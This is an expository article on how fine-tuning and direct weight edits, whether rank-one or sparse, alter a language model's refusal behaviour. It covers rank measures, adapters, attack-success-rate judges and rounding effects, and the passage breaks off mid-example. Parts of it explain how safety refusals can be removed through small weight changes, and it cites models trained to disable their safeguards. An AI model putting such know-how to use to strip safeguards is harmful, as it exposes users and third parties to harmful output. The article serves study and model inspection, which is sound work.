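# Rank-one and sparse weight changes: how fine-tuning alters a language model's safety behaviour

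## What a weight update is, and what it means for one to have a single direction

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, and most models in use have gone through further rounds of adjustment. Each round adds a change to the weights, and researchers have been asking how simple that change is. A change to a grid of millions of numbers may consist mostly of one pattern with a sign and a size. If so, one such pattern might be enough to switch a safety behaviour on or off. Whether changing a small number of individual weights could do the same is a separate question.

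The answers matter to anyone who has to inspect a model that someone else made. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on the sharing site Hugging Face, found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Many hold altered copies of other models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report more than 3,000 altered copies of a single model, Meta's Llama-2 7B, and note that people who release weights often don't release the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have trained thousands of openly available text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

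Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually cannot see the data it was fine-tuned on, but can compare its weights with those of the original. A list of the largest differences will show a harmful change concentrated in a few weights, but may show nothing unusual if the change consists of small adjustments that follow one consistent pattern across a whole weight matrix.

### Matrices, the residual stream and refusal

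Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, with the weights taken from one row of the matrix. Researchers also picture a vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, which is why they talk about directions.

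A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer of the model reads from it through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another. If we ignore some normalisation steps, we could rotate the stream's axes, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, without changing what the model does. A single number in the stream therefore need not mean anything by itself. A property of the text, such as its language or tone, is more likely to correspond to a direction that mixes many of the numbers.

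Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Direct weight editing skips the training: someone calculates a weight change meant to have a chosen effect, then adds it. A well-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats a matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. It takes the vector that enters the matrix when the model reaches a subject's name, searches for an output vector that would make the model give a new answer (England, say, where the correct answer is France), and adds a small correction so that the old key produces the new value. The edits don't carry over to reversed statements, so altering the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle doesn't alter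 the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark.

Refusal is a convenient safety behaviour to study because it is easy to provoke and usually shows in the first words of a reply. Developers fine-tune chat models to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, often with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A change to the weights can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, or make it refuse harmless ones too.

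### Taking an update apart

If W is the original matrix and W′ is the fine-tuned or edited one, the weight update is the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. It has the same shape as W, and each matrix in the model has its own update. When the matrix receives an input vector x, the update adds ΔWx to the output.

The subtraction gives the fine-tuning update only if the original is the model that fine-tuning started from. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared a published fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the main release of its supposed base. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00, when it would be close to 1 for a model and its near descendant. Another published checkpoint of the base model gave 0.995. The difference between the unrelated pair still looked like a fine-tuning update by the usual measures,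 so someone who had used the wrong file could not have told from the result.

Any matrix can be broken into a sum of simple pieces, by a procedure that mathematicians call the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u's are vectors of length one at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix uvᵀ is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. The sizes σ, or singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero, so a rank-one update has a single piece. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) restates the standard result that keeping only the first K pieces gives the best rank-K approximation in the least-squares sense. This approximation is the closest to ΔW in its entries,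 but the model may still behave differently with it.

A small example shows what one piece does. Suppose that an update to a 3×3 matrix is

```
            2    2    1
  ΔW   =   −4   −4   −2
            4    4    2
```

This matrix is 9uvᵀ, with u = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) and v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). For the input x = (1, 1, 2), multiplying v and x entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, v·x = 2, so the output changes by 9 × 2 × u = (6, −12, 12). Multiplying the matrix by x row by row gives the same answer. The input (−2, 0, 1) has a dot product of −1 with v, so the output changes by (−3, 6, −6), which lies on the same line but points the other way. For (1, −1, 0), the dot product is zero, so the output doesn't change.

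Applying the update σuvᵀ to an input x gives σ(v·x)u. The dot product v·x measures how much of v is present in the input, and σ scales the result. The update's contribution to the output is therefore always a multiple of u, whatever the input. Suppose, for illustration, that v tracked how harmful a request looks and that u led later layers towards a refusal. The update would then strengthen refusal on harmful requests, leave neutral ones unchanged, and weaken refusal on inputs that pointed the opposite way along v.

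A signed direction is the fixed pattern uvᵀ together with the sign of the number in front of it, and the magnitude is the size of that number, here 9. Reversing the sign of the coefficient reverses the update's effect, so −9uvᵀ turns the output change for x = (1, 1, 2) from (6, −12, 12) into (−6, 12, −12). Reversing u and v together changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel. Software chooses between these equivalent pairs arbitrarily. When Bro and colleagues ran two standard routines from the same mathematics package on one small matrix, the routines gave the first three pairs of vectors opposite signs. Therefore, u alone does not determine which way an update pushes. Because singular values cannot be negative, the decomposition of −9uvᵀ puts the minus sign in one of the two vectors, and the product of the pieces is still −9uvᵀ.

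A sparse coordinate edit is a different kind of simplification. It changes a small, chosen set of individual weights and leaves the others exactly as they were. Starting from the same example, one could keep two of the four largest entries and drop the rest:

```
            0    0    0
           −4    0    0
            0    4    0
```

For x = (1, 1, 2), this edit changes the output by (0, −4, 4), which points in roughly the same direction as the full update's change and is about a third as large. But the input (1, −1, 0), which produced no change under the full update, now produces a change of (0, −4, −4). The full update depended on a single combination of all three input numbers, while the edit depends on two of them separately. The edit therefore has rank two instead of one, even though it changes fewer weights.

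There are several ways to choose which weights to change. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) uses two. The first ranks the entries of a calculated change by absolute size and keeps the top fraction. The second scores the model's existing weights and sets to zero those that matter for safe replies but less for ordinary ones. "Sparse" is relative, since an edit in the paper that changes only 0.19% of a model's seven billion weights still changes about 13 million of them.

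### Adapters

Many people fine-tune a model by training an adapter instead of adjusting all of the model's weights. The most common type is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 for the width of the original matrix and 8 for the inner dimension that B and A share. If the original matrix is square, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix, and the rank of the update is at most 8. With an inner dimension of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so their product is exactly one piece of the form σuvᵀ.

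An adapter has low rank because its maker built it that way, so its rank is not evidence about what unconstrained fine-tuning would do. An adapter can show that an update of a given rank is sufficient for some change in behaviour. Rank describes a single matrix, though, and a model has many. Altaf measured 168 of them in a model with only half a billion weights. An adapter of rank one at every matrix would have 168 read directions and 168 write directions, so "a single direction" can mean anything from a rank-one edit to one matrix to a rank-one edit to every matrix in the model.

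### Measuring whether a model still refuses

Researchers usually measure the loss of refusal by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A person or a program has to decide what counts as an answer, and the simplest method is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical judge of this kind. Apart from error messages from the provider, it counts a reply as a successful attack if the reply has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 listed refusal phrases. Such a judge will count a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

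The errors can be very large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave it an ASR of 96.0% (144 of 150 cases), while a second language model, which scored how specific and convincing each reply was, gave 2.7% (4 cases). As Nguyen and colleagues note, disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which one is wrong. But errors in keyword matching almost certainly explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

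The ASR also depends on the number of attempts. In another of their tests, an unmodified Llama 2 model received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times with no attack, and a request counted as a success if any of its 100 replies did. The ASR was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the stricter judge.

This weakness matters for weight edits because a model damaged by an edit may produce rambling or broken text, which contains no refusal phrases. Karamat and Chamon score their edits by the absence of these phrases, though they also test general ability. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use a phrase list too, but add a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful content. Classifiers make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that one classifier, Llama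 Guard 3, agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five disagreements, the classifier labelled a reply as compliance when the humans judged it safe.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Fine-tuning is low-rank", "one direction controls refusal" and "changing a few weights will not work" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Discussions of this subject often treat each as following from the one before.

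We can check whether an update is low-rank by examining ΔW, without running the model, but the answer depends on how we measure rank. Altaf finds that real updates have full rank in the strict sense, though a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Such an update is full-rank if we count directions, but it can be close to low-rank if we weight them by strength, as stable rank does.

Testing whether one direction is enough for a behaviour means running the model with only that direction in place. An update could be compressible and still depend on its weaker directions. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026), a study of an image model, offers a hint of this. The model's fine-tuning updates were compressible, but when the experimenters rebuilt some of them from their strongest directions, performance on medical scans improved with each increase in rank and never reached that of the fully fine-tuned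 model. They rebuilt only the updates to certain attention matrices, so part of the shortfall may have come from elsewhere in the model. A direction that accounts for little of an update's total size might also cause most of the change in refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in model activations, which makes it plausible that someone could construct a rank-one edit that removes refusal, but such an edit would not show that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusal through a rank-one change.

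The claim that sparse edits are not enough is vague until we specify how many weights count as few, how the editor may choose them, and how much of the model's general ability must survive. One sparse edit that works would refute the general claim, but the failure of a badly chosen edit is very little evidence for it. The claim also doesn't follow from the one about directions. Changing a single weight is itself a rank-one update, with read and write directions that each lie along a coordinate axis, and the algebra allows both a spread-out direction and a modest set of weights to undo the same behaviour in the same model.

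## How low-rank fine-tuning updates are, and how to measure it

Almost every fine-tuning update has full rank if every nonzero singular value counts, so researchers use less strict measures. Two of these measures, computed from the same singular values, can disagree so much that an update looks like random noise by one and highly structured by the other.

### Five measures of rank

Three of the five common measures depend on energy, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. It also equals the sum of the squared singular values, so we can divide it up among the directions. If r is the highest rank that the shape of the matrix allows, the share of energy in direction i is pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). Altaf compares all five:

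- The **threshold count** is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest one, here 1%.
- The **90% energy rank** is the smallest number of directions, taken from the strongest down, that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The **entropy effective rank**, or eRank, is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It uses the singular values themselves instead of their squares.
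- The **participation ratio** is 1 / Σ pᵢ².
- The **stable rank** is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, which is 1 / p₁.

None of these measures depends on the overall size of the update, so doubling every entry leaves them unchanged. If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, four of the measures give exactly k, and the energy rank gives about 0.9k. The measures diverge when the nonzero singular values are unequal.

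Suppose an update to a 100×100 matrix has one singular value of 10, nine of 4, forty of 2 and fifty of 0.5. Its energy is 100 + 144 + 160 + 12.5 = 416.5, and the strongest direction accounts for 24% of that. The table compares this update with a matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers, using approximate values from the theory of large random matrices.

| Measure | Made-up update | Random matrix |
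|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | about 99 |
| Entropy effective rank | 72 | about 80 |
| 90% energy rank | 43 | about 51 |
| Participation ratio | 13 | about 50 |
| Stable rank | 4.2 | about 25 |

The fifty weakest directions hold only 3% of the energy but make up half of the threshold count. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% of σ₁ would exclude them all and reduce the count from 100 to 50. They barely affect the stable rank, which depends only on the total energy and the strongest direction.

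Three of the measures belong to one family, the Rényi effective ranks, R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0, the formula counts every nonzero direction, and the threshold count is a version of this with a cutoff. With α = 2, it gives the participation ratio, and as α approaches infinity it approaches the stable rank. A higher α gives more weight to the strong directions. R_α never increases with α for any matrix, so a stable rank lower than the participation ratio is not informative about an update. The useful comparison is how far each measure falls below its value for a random matrix.

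### What a random matrix looks like

The random value of the stable rank follows from two facts. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent random numbers with variance 1, its energy is close to mn, and its largest singular value is close to √m + √n. Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives

stable rank ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

For a random square matrix, the stable rank is a quarter of the maximum rank. Some directions are stronger than others even in a matrix with no structure, so a stable rank of 25 out of 100 is not evidence that training has concentrated the change in a few directions. This baseline varies with the matrix's shape. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, it ranges from 25% of the maximum for square matrices to 53% for the narrow ones in the attention layers. Altaf checked the formula by subtracting one random initialisation of this model from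 another, and the results agreed to within one percentage point of the maximum rank for every matrix shape.

An update can fall well below this baseline without being unusual. A model's pretrained weights also fall well below it, and the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than the random value. The baseline helps interpret a measurement, but attributing the result to a particular kind of training requires further comparisons.

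### Strong directions on top of a long tail

Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, adjusting every attention and MLP matrix. (The MLPs are the parts of each layer that process every token separately.) One run on each model made three passes through 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, with fewer than two million tokens in each pass. The table gives the results for Qwen as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

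| Measure | Instruction update | Pretrained weights | Random matrices | Update below random by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% | 78% |

The 97% and the low stable rank are both correct, because a few directions are much stronger than the rest while most of the energy lies in a long tail of weaker ones. The stable rank is 4.5 times lower than the random value, and the strongest direction in each matrix holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix. Altaf reports first thinking that fine-tuning had spread its change over almost every available direction, which is what the 97% alone would suggest. The result doesn't depend on a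 single outlier, since without the strongest direction the stable rank is still only 12.6%, against 44.0% for a random matrix treated in the same way.

The update to SmolLM2 is more concentrated, with a stable rank about one-fourteenth of the random value and 8.3% of the energy in the strongest direction.

These updates are still far from rank one. A rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1 and a top-1 energy share of 100%. When we convert Qwen's percentages into numbers of directions, the average stable rank ranges from about 8 for the attention key matrices to about 125 for the MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. Keeping only the strongest direction in every matrix would discard about 96% of the energy in Qwen's update and about 92% in SmolLM2's. These are averages, so some individual matrices may be closer to rank one. The model's behaviour might also depend mostly on these strongest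 directions, but we can't determine that from the spectrum.

Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of published checkpoints with up to eight billion parameters. Seven pairs consisted of a base model and its instruction-following version, three were successive stages in the training of OLMo 2 1B, and three consisted of a base model and a version specialised for code or mathematics. In every pair, the threshold count was between 91% and 99%, and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than the random value. The upper end of that range comes from the last two OLMo stages, whose changes are so small that rounding of the stored weights may have distorted them. Without those two, the range is 1.6 to about 9. In Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the set, the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than the random value.

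This helps to explain an earlier finding that fine-tuning is not low-rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and calculated how many directions were needed to capture 90% of the update's energy. After 250 million tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with more training. It was higher in the MLPs than in the attention layers, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

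Biderman and colleagues closely examined one attention matrix with a maximum rank of 4,096. The update's spectrum resembled that of the original weights, which needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90% of their energy. A random square matrix of that size would need about 2,090. They concluded that the spectra were not extraordinary, which is true by this measure. But the 90% energy rank changes little when an update has a few strong directions, because most of the directions it counts are in the tail. Their result is good evidence that a low-rank matrix cannot reproduce most of such an update's energy, but much weaker evidence that the update has no strong directions.

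Some researchers have measured the whole weight matrix before and after training instead of the update. Altaf discusses one such study, by Wu and colleagues, which found that the entropy effective rank hardly changed and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. But an update can move each singular value of the full matrix by no more than the update's own largest singular value, so this method is unlikely to detect much change when the update is small compared with the weights. Post-training changed the effective rank of the weights of Qwen3-0.6B by 0.13%, and a random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, even though it ruined the model's arithmetic.

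### Concentration is not a mark of alignment training

If the spectrum of an instruction update is concentrated, the reason might be that learning to be a helpful assistant is a simple change. To test this, Altaf trained the same two models on other kinds of text, with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. Separate sets of runs used Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each document in random order. The models could learn little from the shuffled articles except how common each word was.

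| Training data | Qwen stable rank | Qwen top-1 share | SmolLM2 stable rank | SmolLM2 top-1 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |

On Qwen, the differences between updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code are too small to distinguish from zero. On SmolLM2, the differences are much larger than those between repeated runs, but the instruction update falls between the other two. The code runs took fewer optimiser steps because code files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the code updates became less concentrated and differed even more from the instruction updates, so the mismatch in steps did not cause the difference.

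The scrambled text contained almost nothing to learn, yet it produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in one direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Nobody has explained why. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly push the model towards common words, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates do that too.

The control for preference training was stricter. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Altaf ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a control from the same starting model on the same pairs, with the labels swapped in a random half so that there was no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on the original labels favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance.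 But the two updates were almost the same size and shape, with stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5%.

The updates from the real and half-swapped runs also pointed in similar directions. For each matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measured how much the spaces they span overlap, with identical spaces scoring 1. The real and half-swapped runs scored 0.27. Two real runs with different random seeds and data samples scored 0.28, and random directions score about 0.04. Most of DPO's effect on the strongest directions was therefore unrelated to the preferences. The result comes from one small model that learned its preferences only modestly, and because half the labels were still correct, the half-swapped run shares more with the real run than a run with purely random labels would.

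The directions carry some information about the data, more than the shape of the spectrum does. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of text overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, while instruction, Wikipedia and code runs overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.13. An inspector who finds a concentrated update therefore learns that someone fine-tuned the model, but would have to look at which directions are strong to find out what the fine-tuning was for. Altaf did not investigate what any of the directions do.

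### How reinforcement learning came to look both sparse and full-rank

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Although sparse, the reinforcement learning updates were nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank in the four models for which they report it.

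An update can be both sparse and full-rank. A 4,096×4,096 update with nonzero entries along its whole diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes only one weight in 4,096, but it has full rank. An update whose entries all equal the same nonzero number changes every weight and has rank one. If 5% of the entries in a matrix of this size change at scattered positions, each row has about 200 nonzero entries, and the matrix is very unlikely to be low-rank.

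The 99% figure also doesn't measure concentration, because it counts directions without weighting them by strength. Different measures can give very different results for the same update. Altaf reports that in the preference stage of OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the update's entries are exactly zero, the threshold count is 91% of the maximum, and the stable rank is 1.2%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that change is enough. Using DPO and a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME, they trained a model in full, then started again from the original weights and froze all those that had not changed the first time. The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on a set of reasoning tests for DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics problems for PRIME. The final weights of the restricted and full runs matched in 94.0%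 of positions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Freezing most of a model can therefore be harmless, but the trained subset was much larger than a handful of chosen weights. It contained between 5% and 30% of a model with billions of parameters, spread over nearly all its matrices, and they could identify it only after a full training run.

### Rounding accounts for much of the sparsity

The published checkpoints in the study used bf16, a 16-bit number format with only about eight binary digits of precision. The gaps between the values it can represent grow with their size. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts at one value must move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and the common Adam optimiser usually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate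 at each step. The weight would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small steps can build up, and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that, in models with up to seven billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-1.7B, with only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changing per step. The copy of the model that generated answers during training was in effect 50 to 150 steps out of date.

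These figures describe single steps, but changes accumulate over a whole run. Experiments that vary the step size or the precision of the weights give better evidence of what causes the sparsity in a finished model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were in 32-bit format, though the model performed no better.

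Altaf produced the effect by accident, without reinforcement learning. In a first round of fine-tuning that stored the weights in bf16, between 77% and 98% of them never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how they are compared. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 96.0% of weights were unchanged in one published model, Eurus-7b-kto, but a tolerance a thousand times smaller reduced the figure to 71.8%. For another model, deepseek-math-7b-rl, the figures were 68.5% and 68.1%. A fixed tolerance misses real changes to very small weights, because bf16 can represent much finer differences there. Zhu and colleagues used a test that effectively checks whether the stored values are identical. On a mostly newer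 set of models, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

A large difference between the two kinds of training therefore remains, and rounding alone cannot explain it, since both sets of checkpoints went through the same format. Reinforcement learning's smaller learning rates probably explain part of it. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Mukherjee and colleagues instead emphasise how close the training data is to what the model would already say. Supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, and some of those comparisons rely on public checkpoints that may also differ in their learning rates. Sparsity also depends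 on when it is measured. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that it falls as training continues in models of one and four billion parameters.

The positions of the surviving changes follow a pattern too. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the layer they examined, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They attribute the extra overlap to the structure of the pretrained weights. When they scrambled that structure in selected layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

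Small weights were also more likely than average to change. The rounding rule predicts this, because a small weight needs only a small update to reach the next value that bf16 can store.

Rounding can also distort measurements of rank, because it adds faint noise to the update, and noise has nearly full rank. Altaf simulated this noise for the published pairs and measured what share of each update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. For most pairs, the share was more than 90%. For the last two stages of OLMo 2, it was 13% (preference training) and 3% (reinforcement learning). Mukherjee and colleagues measured the same kind of small, late-stage update in the same format, so some of their 99% may well come from rounding too.

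### Adapters have low rank because someone chose it

Researchers choose an adapter's rank before training, but they measure the stable rank of a full fine-tuning update afterwards. The adapter's rank affects what the model learns. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to follow programming instructions and tested it on a standard set of coding problems. After four passes through the data, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the problems, the rank-64 adapter 41.7%, and the rank-256 adapter 49.8%, which matched the best result from full fine-tuning. On a general mixture of instructions and conversations, lower-rank adapters also matched full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may need an even lower rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one adapters can match full training there, even though the full updates count as nearly full-rank. A full update can evidently have a much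 higher rank than the task requires.

An adapter that performs as well as a full fine-tune may still change the model differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the strongest singular directions of the fine-tuned weight matrices. They found that adapters had introduced new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning had not. Results from experiments with adapters may therefore not generalise to fully fine-tuned models.

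Even without an imposed limit, the rank of an update depends on the requested change and on which parts of the model can be trained. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, studied this in a model small enough to retrain many times, with 31 million parameters in six blocks and a width of 256. They trained it only on invented facts, each linking a subject to an object through one of six relationships. The basic version had 120,000 subjects and 400 possible objects for each relationship. They then used full fine-tuning to change one fact, to change ten facts in the same way, to change ten facts in different ways, or to make the model forget a whole relationship by training it to give the same answer for every subject. For each matrix, they counted the directions that held 95% of the update.

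Changing one fact needed fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions. A random square matrix of that size would need about 155. Changing ten facts or forgetting a relationship needed many more directions than changing one fact, especially in the MLPs. Restricting training to some of the blocks raised the rank of the remaining updates by up to 27% for a single edit, but lowered it for the larger changes, in some cases by a factor of ten. Edits to individual facts could still succeed at the lower rank.

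The measured rank of a full fine-tuning update was a poor guide to the adapter rank needed to make the same edit. Full fine-tuning used many directions to change ten facts in the same way, but a rank-32 adapter was enough. Ten different changes required an adapter of rank 64 or more. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained only a few blocks, full fine-tuning produced lower-rank updates. However, rank-32 adapters generally needed several blocks to complete an edit, while adapters of rank 64 or more did not. They conclude that updates of quite different ranks can produce similar edits in the same model.

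## When a few coordinates can stand in for a rank-one update

The rank of an update does not tell us whether changing a few individual weights could have had the same effect. Algebra can answer part of this question. For small changes, the answer depends on a single matrix, the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights.

### The most that each kind of edit can gain

Let S be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the average safety score of a model's replies to harmful requests. The gradient G has the same shape as the weight matrix, and its entry Gᵢⱼ is the rate at which S rises as that weight rises. A small update Δ changes S by approximately

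⟨G, Δ⟩ = Σ GᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ

which means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Since a larger update has a larger effect, a fair comparison fixes the Frobenius norm of Δ (the square root of its energy) at some value ρ. The largest possible gain is then ρ‖G‖, and the update that achieves it is proportional to G.

A rank-one update of norm ρ has the form ρabᵀ, where a and b have length one, and its gain is ρaᵀGb. The maximum of aᵀGb is σ₁(G), the largest singular value of G, reached when a and b are the corresponding singular vectors. The best rank-one gain is therefore ρσ₁(G). In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version as part of a method for keeping a model safe while fine-tuning it for other tasks. The best update of rank r keeps the r strongest directions of G in proportion to their singular values and gains ρ√(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).

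For a sparse coordinate edit, suppose we have chosen which k weights to change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best changes are proportional to the corresponding entries of G, and the gain is ρ times the norm of those entries. So we should choose the k weights whose entries in G are largest in absolute value.

Dividing both gains by ρ‖G‖ shows that the best rank-one update beats the best k-entry edit when the top-1 energy share of G is greater than the share of G's energy in its k largest entries. Otherwise the sparse edit does at least as well.

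Either can win. A one-entry edit never beats the best rank-one update, because it is itself a rank-one update. But if G has ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, any two diagonal entries already beat every rank-one update. If G is a 4,096×4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, its strongest direction holds about 0.1% of the energy, and roughly 900 of its 16.8 million entries hold as much. Suppose instead that the strongest direction held 4% of the energy, the average that Altaf found for one model's instruction updates, and that the sizes of the entries still looked Gaussian. A sparse edit would then need about 66,000 entries, or 0.4% of the matrix, to match it. (Altaf measured updates and not gradients of refusal, so this only illustrates the scale.)

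There is some reason to expect gradients to have strong directions. For a single token, G is exactly rank one because it is the outer product of the gradient at the matrix's output and the vector at its input. Over many harmful requests, G is a sum of such products, and it stays close to rank one only if the requests share an input direction and push the output the same way.

Qi and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this. They fine-tuned two models on four ordinary tasks and periodically added a safety correction of fixed norm. Compared with fine-tuning alone, corrections along the full gradient lowered the attack success rate by 15.5 percentage points on average, while rank-32 corrections lowered it by 13.6. The full gradient should do better at equal norm, and the small gap suggests that 32 directions contain most of what matters for safety, though the attack success rate need not move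 in proportion to S. The full-gradient corrections also reduced task performance by 12.7 points, against 6.6 for the rank-32 ones, so two updates with the same norm can do very different amounts of damage to task performance.

All of this relies on the approximation ⟨G, Δ⟩, which gets worse as the update grows. Qi and colleagues checked it by predicting the effects of small rank-32 changes and then measuring them on new harmful requests. At their usual norm, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the judge that had supplied the gradient and 0.84 with an independent judge. At twice that norm, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.68.

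### A worked example

Suppose G is exactly rank one, the case most favourable to a rank-one update, and its vectors u and v have no special relation to the coordinate axes. The entries of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions look like independent Gaussian numbers. Each entry of uvᵀ is then a product of two such numbers, so it is very large only when both are large. These products are much more unequal in size than Gaussian numbers, which helps a sparse edit.

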